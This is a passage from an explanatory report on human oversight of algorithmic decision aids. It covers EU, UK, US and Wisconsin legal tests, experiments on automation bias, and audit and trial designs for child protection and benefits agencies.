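The SCHUFA case closed another loophole in the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and pointed out that its clients made the decisions. The German court saw a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

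The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank gave credit. A German court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes such scoring as prohibited in principle. The German court must decide whether national law contains a valid exception.

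The ruling does not set a percentage above which a score becomes decisive. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, so a case with different facts could end differently. Douglas County's score would probably not meet the test, because it rarely changed a decision. SCHUFA passed its scores to other companies, so it is less certain how the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and employs the officer who acts on it.

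In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The Commission's proposal, which is separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties, is still pending, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

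### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, such as risk scoring, produced the decision.

The Act does not define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case meet the test. A government could use this power to require a proper review of the file, or to declare that a quick confirmation is enough.

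Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation may make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about them, lets them comment and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A claim for disability benefit would normally involve health data, so an agency that automated the decision would need the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions.

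The intelligence services have a different test, under which their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who confirms everything without reading it has still had an opportunity. Because Parliament worded the test for everyone else differently, meaningful involvement presumably requires more than a chance to object. How much more is uncertain, and UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

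### US federal agencies and California businesses

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to public services. An aid can qualify even if a person makes the final decision.

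The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. They must test a system before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A tool like ICE's detention assessment would plausibly fall under these rules. Douglas County's hotline and Wisconsin's courts do not, because the memorandum binds only federal agencies.

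California's privacy regulator has written the most specific description of what a human reviewer must do. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise the business must tell people about the technology and, if they ask, explain how it was used. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

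The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They apply to businesses and not to public agencies, so they could cover a private hospital but not a county's child protection office.

### Written warnings to Wisconsin judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings to accompany scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw his COMPAS scores. He argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker would not reveal how it calculated the scores.

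The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the tool. Judges may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains the scores must carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that some studies have questioned whether it treats minorities unfairly, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

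These warnings give judges general reasons why COMPAS might be wrong, but don't help them tell whether it is wrong about the defendant in front of them. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, a similarly general warning made almost no difference while participants had the aid. However, those participants were clinical novices rather than judges, and no trial has tested the Wisconsin warnings.

The duty to give other reasons also may not reveal a score's influence. A judge who has seen a high score can list a defendant's past convictions and unstable work history as independent grounds, and may sincerely believe they were. The written reasons would look the same even if the score had made those facts seem more serious.

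### An officer who confirms 98 of 100 scores

Suppose an officer at a benefits agency reviews 100 claims, each with a score and a recommendation to pay or refuse. She confirms 98 of the recommendations and spends less than a minute on each. The table applies each set of rules to her or, if the rules would not cover her, to someone in a similar position whom they would.

| Rules | What a court or regulator would ask | What the rules leave open |
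|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Did the maker enable her to understand the aid and stay aware of automation bias? Did the agency give her training, authority and support? | How much time counts as support, and whether she has to catch any errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did she have real influence, or did the score play a determining role? | How often officers must depart from a score before it stops being decisive |
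| UK Act of 2025 | Was her involvement meaningful, given how far profiling produced the result? | What "meaningful" requires, unless ministers define it |
| US memorandum, for a federal officer | Was the score a principal basis for the decision? Did the agency test the aid, train her and offer appeals? | What test result would be good enough |
| California rules, for a private lender | Did she analyse the output and other relevant information, and could she change the result? | How a lender would prove that she analysed anything |
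| *Loomis*, for a sentencing judge | Did the report carry the warnings, and did the judge give other reasons? | Whether the warnings or reasons changed anything |

The 98 percent figure doesn't show how often the officer followed recommendations to refuse a claim. A court would need to count those separately from recommendations to pay, because what mattered in SCHUFA was how often a low score led to a refusal. If the aid recommended paying 90 claims and refusing 10, and the officer reversed two refusals, she followed only 80 percent of the recommendations to refuse. If it recommended refusing all 100 and she reversed two, she followed 98 percent, which is much closer to the pattern in SCHUFA.

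The short reviews are stronger evidence against the officer, although that depends on the file. A minute may be enough to see that a required document is missing, but not to read 40 pages about someone's income. An officer who skipped those pages would probably fail California's requirement to analyse other relevant information. At the Douglas County team's pace of twelve minutes per case, 100 reviews would take 20 hours instead of less than an hour and 40 minutes, so an agency that bought the aid to save staff time has a reason to prefer a looser reading of the law.

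Under the GDPR, adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, so organisations have an incentive to make the reviewer's role look substantial. The US memorandum reduces this incentive because its safeguards can apply whether or not a person reviews the output.

Most of these tests concern how the officer works, not whether she is right. Suppose 15 of the 98 recommendations she confirmed were wrong, even though she spent ten minutes on each claim. She would probably still pass every test, except perhaps the federal one if the agency's testing had included its staff. If all 98 were correct but she had confirmed them in seconds, she could fail several.

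### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran an experiment with Yiling Chen on how lay people used risk scores, believes that laws requiring human oversight wrongly assume people will notice and correct an algorithm's errors. He found that all 41 policies he reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) relied on people to do this. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some insisted that staff keep their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful".

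Green argues that the evidence does not show that people can reliably oversee decision aids. People often defer to wrong advice, reject good advice, or respond to advice in biased ways, and explanations do not reliably help. A legal right to override the advice therefore protects the public only if the person holding that right can tell when to use it.

He also argues that oversight rules can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it, because the promise that a person will check the output makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial tool. When something goes wrong, the frontline worker gets the blame, while the vendor and the officials who chose the tool can say they never left the decision to software. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

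The claim that human oversight makes flawed systems seem legitimate is plausible but harder to prove than the claim about performance. When DWP disclosed that it was testing a model for benefit reviews, it presented human decisions as its main safeguard. But the disclosure doesn't show whether the department would have gone ahead without promising that safeguard. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt after removing most human checks, so a flawed system does not always need a human reviewer to make it acceptable.

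### When oversight works

Some staff do correct errors, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did during the scoring fault, and the judge in Dane County did better than the tool would have alone. These results count against using Green's argument as a reason to remove people from decisions.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the oversight they propose will work. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. His proposal does not depend on the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Oversight works in some places and fails in others, as it did with most of the mid-Atlantic city's bail judges, so it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence that oversight will work there.

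The evidence would be hard to collect. A trial may need a very large number of cases, and many of the errors that staff missed would stay hidden because staff decisions affect which outcomes are recorded (the selective labels problem). Agencies could pool their results or test staff on old cases with independently known outcomes. A strict requirement might also keep a useful tool out of a small county that could not afford the study, and the delay would harm children there.

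Tests before launch also cannot show how officers will review scores after a year of use. Officers who caught most errors in a two-week test might later confirm 98 of 100 scores in under a minute each. Approval would therefore have to expire unless the agency repeated the test with experienced users. The US memorandum already requires testing before use and monitoring afterwards, but it does not require agencies to show that reviewers catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the EU AI Act refer to current research on automation bias, and the delay to those standards leaves time to include it.

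## Design and management measures, and how they have been tested

The laws mostly leave agencies to decide how staff should work with an aid. An agency can change when staff see the output, what data the aid learns from, and what managers do with the results. Researchers have tested several measures to counter user feedback, some of them on professionals. Measures to counter data feedback and organisational feedback are based mostly on theory and on experience with systems that went wrong.

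### Judging the case first

Douglas County's teams reach a preliminary decision before they uncover the score. A written record of that decision would show when the score changed it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

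When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71 percent of the time, and those who gave their own answer before seeing it agreed 65 percent of the time. The lower agreement did not improve accuracy, even though only about half of the flags were right. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91 and 90 percent. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer may therefore protect people from an aid's errors partly by making them ignore its corrections.

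Physicians in a later trial changed their answers more readily. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group consulted it from the start, and the other answered alone first. The second group's score rose from 75 to 82 percent after it saw the AI's answers. The first group scored 85 percent, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 points higher than the second, a gap less likely to be due to chance.

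The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians had little to gain from forming a view without it. The order might matter more with a weaker aid. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference could also be due to chance.

An agency that records first judgements should also withhold them from the AI aid. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but it also received the physician's answers. Its answers overlapped fully with the physician's in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it had not received them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same kind of influence. A physician may mistake the AI's answer for an independent second opinion when it partly repeats her own.

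Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether first judgements drift towards the aid over time. They did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, even though people always answered before seeing the AI's response. Recording first judgements is therefore better for detecting user feedback than for preventing it.

### Prompts that force reflection

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three methods of making people think before they accept advice. Participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient, with the three methods combined.

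| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people who got prompts were still far less accurate than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people who got prompts also rejected some good suggestions. From the figures, their accuracy when the AI was right appears to have fallen from about 72 to 67 percent.

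The 199 participants were lay people who took part online for about 15 minutes. A caseworker who gets the same prompt thirty times a week might learn to click through it. The prompts also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they could widen differences among staff. People who liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design is safest.

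### Withholding recommendations

An aid could also withhold its recommendation where the person is likely to do better alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone led to the right choice 76 percent of the time. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them.

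| Aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Recommends whatever is most often right for the personality type | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on types where the participant could judge better | 78.8% |
| Designed only for the sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |

The best aid always gave a recommendation, but its designers ignored the engineers among the applicants when deciding what it should recommend. It sometimes gave bad advice on engineers, but participants mostly overrode that advice. An aid can therefore be more useful without being more accurate on its own. To build such an aid, designers have to know what staff already judge well. McLaughlin and Spiess knew this because they had invented the applicants. A hotline's developers would have to find it out, and they often have no outcomes for closed reports.

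Researchers have also tested withholding AI predictions from clinicians, with mixed results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. When the AI's prediction was likely to mislead them, clinicians chose correctly 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw the prediction. A third arrangement hid such predictions and told clinicians that the model had deferred to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI.

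They did this even though each had confirmed that a hidden prediction did not mean the condition was absent. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. A hotline team might similarly take a blank score as a sign of low risk and close the report. The test also favored the aid, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A real aid would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

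### Reasons, planted errors and unaided work

Many agencies ask staff to explain an override but not an agreement, which makes agreeing easier whatever the merits of the case. In the earlier hotline example, where a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1, a team should investigate when it puts the risk of abuse above 10 percent. If the aid recommends investigation and the effort of writing reasons for an override counts as a loss of 0.3, the team will investigate at any risk above 7 percent. If the team has to write reasons for either decision, the effort is the same for both and the threshold returns to 10 percent.

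That argument extends the theory in McLaughlin and Spiess, and it needs to be tested on real staff. Writing reasons takes time, and staff may paste in stock phrases, particularly for the many cases where they agree with the aid. An agency could reduce the burden by requiring reasons for a random tenth of decisions, as long as it tells staff which ones only after they have decided.

Planting errors measures automation bias more directly. The agency takes old cases with well-established outcomes, attaches a wrong score to some of them and counts how many errors staff catch. Dratsch and colleagues did much the same with radiologists. If ten caseworkers each review 20 planted errors and together catch 120 of the 200, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of roughly 7 points either way. For one caseworker who catches 12 of 20, the margin is about 21 points, so the test estimates the agency's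 catch rate much more precisely than hers. The agency also needs a group that reviews the same cases without scores, because staff would have misjudged some of them anyway.

Managers must never attach a false score to a live case, where it could harm a family. They should also tell staff that tests take place. This may make staff more careful for a while, which would be welcome, but the measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

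Regular periods without the aid could help staff keep their skills and show early whether those skills were fading. But in Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who lost the aid went on making its errors, so a week without scores might reveal a bad habit without fixing it. The novices in those experiments were not corrected, and an agency might do better by combining unaided weeks with feedback on known cases. If the scores reduce injuries to children, as the Colorado trial suggests, withholding them could put the children whose cases come up in those weeks at greater risk.

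### Auditing a random sample of closed reports

Measures against data feedback need some information that does not depend on the score. Suppose a county closes 5,000 reports a year without investigation. It draws 200 of them at random and gives them to experienced reviewers who cannot see the scores. The reviewers read the original report, later calls and hospital records. In 10 cases they conclude that the child was seriously harmed and that an investigation would probably have prevented it.

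The estimated rate of harmful misses is 10 / 200, or 5 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. This formula is a little crude when the count is small. Wilson's method, which suits small counts better, gives a range from 2.7 to 9.0 percent. Across the year's closed reports, that means about 250 harmful misses, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 135 to 450.

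The margin makes it hard to compare one year with the next. If the following audit found 6 misses, the fall from 5 to 3 percent could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin would require about 800 reviews.

A county might prefer to review a larger share of the closed reports with high scores, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose it reviews 100 high-scoring reports and finds 8 misses, and reviews 100 others and finds 2. That is again 10 misses in 200, or 5 percent. But if only a tenth of all closed reports had high scores, the estimated miss rate across all closed reports is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.6 percent.

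These reviewers work from records, so they will miss harm that nobody recorded. Sending investigators to a random sample of homes would reveal more, but an investigation is a serious intrusion and can end with a child's removal. In some cases the law gives the agency no grounds to visit. Choosing at random which serious allegations to ignore would be worse. Random selection should therefore be limited to reports where experienced staff could reasonably decide either to investigate or not, and where the law allows both choices. Reviewers who come across a child in danger must be free to act, even if this spoils the data.

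Benefits agencies have an easier task because they can check claims at random while continuing to pay them. The Dutch benefits agency's random checks helped correct the weight its model gave to nationality, although the correction took years. This is the closest thing to a field test of random checking, but it had no comparison group.

An audit of 200 cases is better for measuring an error than for preventing one. If developers retrained the aid on those cases and 5,000 others in which staff had copied its output, a gap of 2 points could grow to as much as 52 under Taori and Hashimoto's formula. To limit that growth, developers would have to give the audited cases extra weight or collect many more of them. The county would also need a separate sample of investigated families to estimate how many investigations were unnecessary.

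### Cleaner data for the next version

Before retraining an aid, developers need to know which past decisions it influenced. The case system can record whether staff saw the score, which version produced it, and what they had decided before seeing it. Setting up these records before launch takes little work, but reconstructing the information later is nearly impossible. With the records, developers could leave the aided decisions out of the training data or check whether including them changes the model.

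Unaided decisions are not always a representative sample, however. In Douglas County, staff handle urgent calls without a score, so a model trained only on unaided decisions would learn mostly from those calls. Cases from a trial that randomizes who sees the score, as the county's did, would be much better training data.

Developers can also train a model to predict an outcome that someone outside the agency records, such as hospital visits for injuries, instead of removals. Grimon and Mills used these visits to judge whether their tool helped. A caseworker cannot make such a prediction come true by removing the child. But injuries that reach a hospital are rare, so the model would have fewer examples to learn from. It would also miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit and underrate the danger to children whose parents avoid doctors.

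Some inputs, such as the number of past reports that staff screened in, mainly count how often an agency has looked at a family. Dropping them would stop a needless investigation from raising the family's next score. It could also make the score much less accurate, since past reports predict whether a child will be removed from home. Developers could measure the loss by recalculating old scores without these counts and checking how well each version predicts injuries recorded in hospitals. If the counts improved predictions of removals but not of injuries, that would be a good reason to drop them.

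One compromise is to replace the number of investigations with their findings. Dropping an input may also achieve less than it seems to, because other inputs can carry the same information. In the Dutch model, the indicator based on age and the citizen service number did so.

No one has directly tested any of these three measures on professionals' decisions over several rounds of retraining. The simulations and theory behind them show only what could happen, so an agency would have to use its own audits to check whether the measures worked.

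### Override records, outcomes and workload

To learn whether overrides help, managers could count how often each person's overrides turn out to be right. But the estimates for individuals would be imprecise, as they were for the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. If 12 of a caseworker's 20 checked overrides were right, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

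Managers could still use such records to find the kinds of case in which the office as a whole overrides the aid when it shouldn't. They should also examine cases where staff agreed with the aid, for the same reason that staff should explain their agreement. If managers check only overrides, or use the results in appraisals, staff will have a new reason to follow the aid.

Staff need to learn what happened in their cases to tell good advice from bad. Hotline workers rarely do, and the outcomes that are easiest to report back to them are one-sided. If the agency tells them the result of every investigation and most find nothing serious, they will see many false alarms and hardly any misses, and may start to close too many reports. Adding the results of the audit would correct this.

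Single dramatic cases can also mislead, as they misled some of the bail judges. An agency could instead show a team outcomes in batches, such as the results of its last 50 similar reports. The main evidence for showing staff outcomes comes from experiments in which feedback was quick and answers were clear, so the effect in child protection is uncertain.

Workload limits are meant to give people enough time for checking. Rosbach and colleagues found that professionals relied more on AI under time pressure, but they did not test a caseload limit. At Douglas County's average of twelve minutes per report, a team with six hours for reviews can handle 30 reports a day. If 40 arrive, the agency has to add staff, accept a backlog or let the reviews get shorter. A limit makes managers face that choice openly. A minimum time on screen would be a weaker rule, because people can wait without reading.

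### What a public register leaves out

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use so that outsiders can question them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. They focused on Avola, which applies written legal rules to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Four of the study's eight participants came from the city, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

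The register described the data that Avola uses, the laws it applies and how to complain, and stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. It stated that the city had assessed privacy and fundamental rights, but not who did the assessments or what the results were. Participants could not tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of the software. The register also did not give error rates or explain what happens after someone complains.

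The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. In answer to a question about errors, the city said they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. It had no figure for errors, so a fuller register would not have helped much on this point.

Information about caseworkers' working conditions was also missing. One participant from civil society suspected that time pressure discouraged caseworkers from disagreeing with Avola, and that they had to justify any disagreement in a report that quality staff checked. If so, caseworkers have this extra work only when they override a recommendation, as in the hotline example. A register could publish relevant facts, such as caseloads, override rates for each kind of recommendation and the latest audit results.

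The study shows what one register omitted. Its small group of participants described possible harms but did not measure them, and the study did not test whether publishing more would change any decisions. A register may still help inside an organisation, because someone has to list the systems, identify their risks and ask for the missing documents. Keeping it current takes staff time, and an outdated register may give false reassurance.

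### Appeals and conditions for withdrawal

Appeals can correct individual errors, and reviewing them together can also reveal patterns. De Troya and colleagues learned that complaints about Avola go to the caseworker responsible for the case. That caseworker may have approved the error, and would find it hard to notice that colleagues have received the same complaint. An agency could instead send appeals to a separate reviewer and record which rule, input or score each successful appeal concerned. For example, if 30 of 40 successful appeals concerned the same outdated database, the agency would know what to repair and which other decisions to reopen.

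A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are right, since the Dutch benefits model also drew few objections. The random audit covers people who never appeal, so appeals and the audit work best together.

An agency should also decide before launch what would make it stop using the aid. After launch, it will have spent money and promised savings, and managers will find reasons to put off stopping. The Dutch benefits agency, for example, stopped using its model only when it needed the reviewers for other work.

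Suppose a county decides to suspend the aid when an audit of 200 closed reports clearly shows a miss rate above 5 percent. By Wilson's method, the audit would need to find at least 17 misses, or 8.5 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, most audits would find fewer and the aid would stay in use. A more cautious plan would be to order a larger audit at 12 misses and suspend the aid if that audit confirmed the problem. The county should also measure the miss rate before launch, since withdrawing the aid makes little sense if staff missed even more without it.

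### Staff who gain and lose the aid at different times

Most of these measures have been tested only briefly or not at all. Wang and Baiocchi propose a longer trial, called a stepped double wedge, that an agency could run while it introduces an aid. The agency would randomly assign staff to different schedules. Some would have the aid throughout, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it partway through, on different dates.

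A trial with five periods has ten possible schedules: always on, never on, four that switch on partway through, and four that switch off partway through. Wang and Baiocchi illustrate the design with 20 people. If an agency divides them among the schedules roughly as their formula recommends, the fourth period looks like this.

| Position in the fourth period | People |
|---|---|
| Have had the aid since the start | 5 |
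| Get the aid for the first time | 2 |
| Lose the aid after having it since the start | 2 |
| Have not had the aid yet | 5 |
| Gained or lost it in an earlier period | 6 |

Comparisons among the first four rows give the immediate, habituation, global and skill effects at the same date. For example, the skill effect is the difference between the two people who have just lost the aid and the five who have not had it yet. People who will switch later count as long-term users or non-users until they do, so the design needs fewer staff. But these comparisons do not use the six people who switched earlier.

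Because of that loss, the staggered trial can need many staff. Wang and Baiocchi simulated staff whose agreement with the aid rose with use, and compared the staggered trial with one that randomises individual cases. If agreement eventually rose by 20 percentage points, the staggered trial estimated the overall effect more accurately than the other trial once it had about 175 people. It needed about 833 people for a rise of 10 points and 3,678 for a rise of 5. An agency that has few staff and wants only the overall effect would do better to give some people the aid throughout and others none. Only the staggered trial can separate all four effects without further assumptions about how people change.

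The case system would show or hide scores according to a schedule stored under each person's staff number. It would calculate and save a score for every case, even when staff don't see it, so that researchers could count how often decisions agreed with the score in both groups. Developers would have to leave the aid unchanged until the trial ended.

Child protection teams discuss cases together, so staff on different schedules would influence one another. Everyone in an office would therefore have to switch at the same time. A study with five periods would need at least ten offices, and one with three periods at least six, but reliable results would require several times as many. Douglas County draws its teams from about 40 people in one place, so it would have to join with other counties. The counties could agree on three six-month periods and measure results by hospital injuries and blind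 reviews of closed reports, as well as by agreement with the score.

Staggered starting dates should be easy to arrange, because agencies often introduce software one office at a time. But only two of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed used them. Taking away an aid that an office already uses is harder to defend, and is fair only while nobody knows whether the aid helps. The counties would need a rule for ending the trial early if one group of children clearly fared worse. Managers would also learn from the offices that lost the aid how well staff could cope if it ever had to be withdrawn everywhere.
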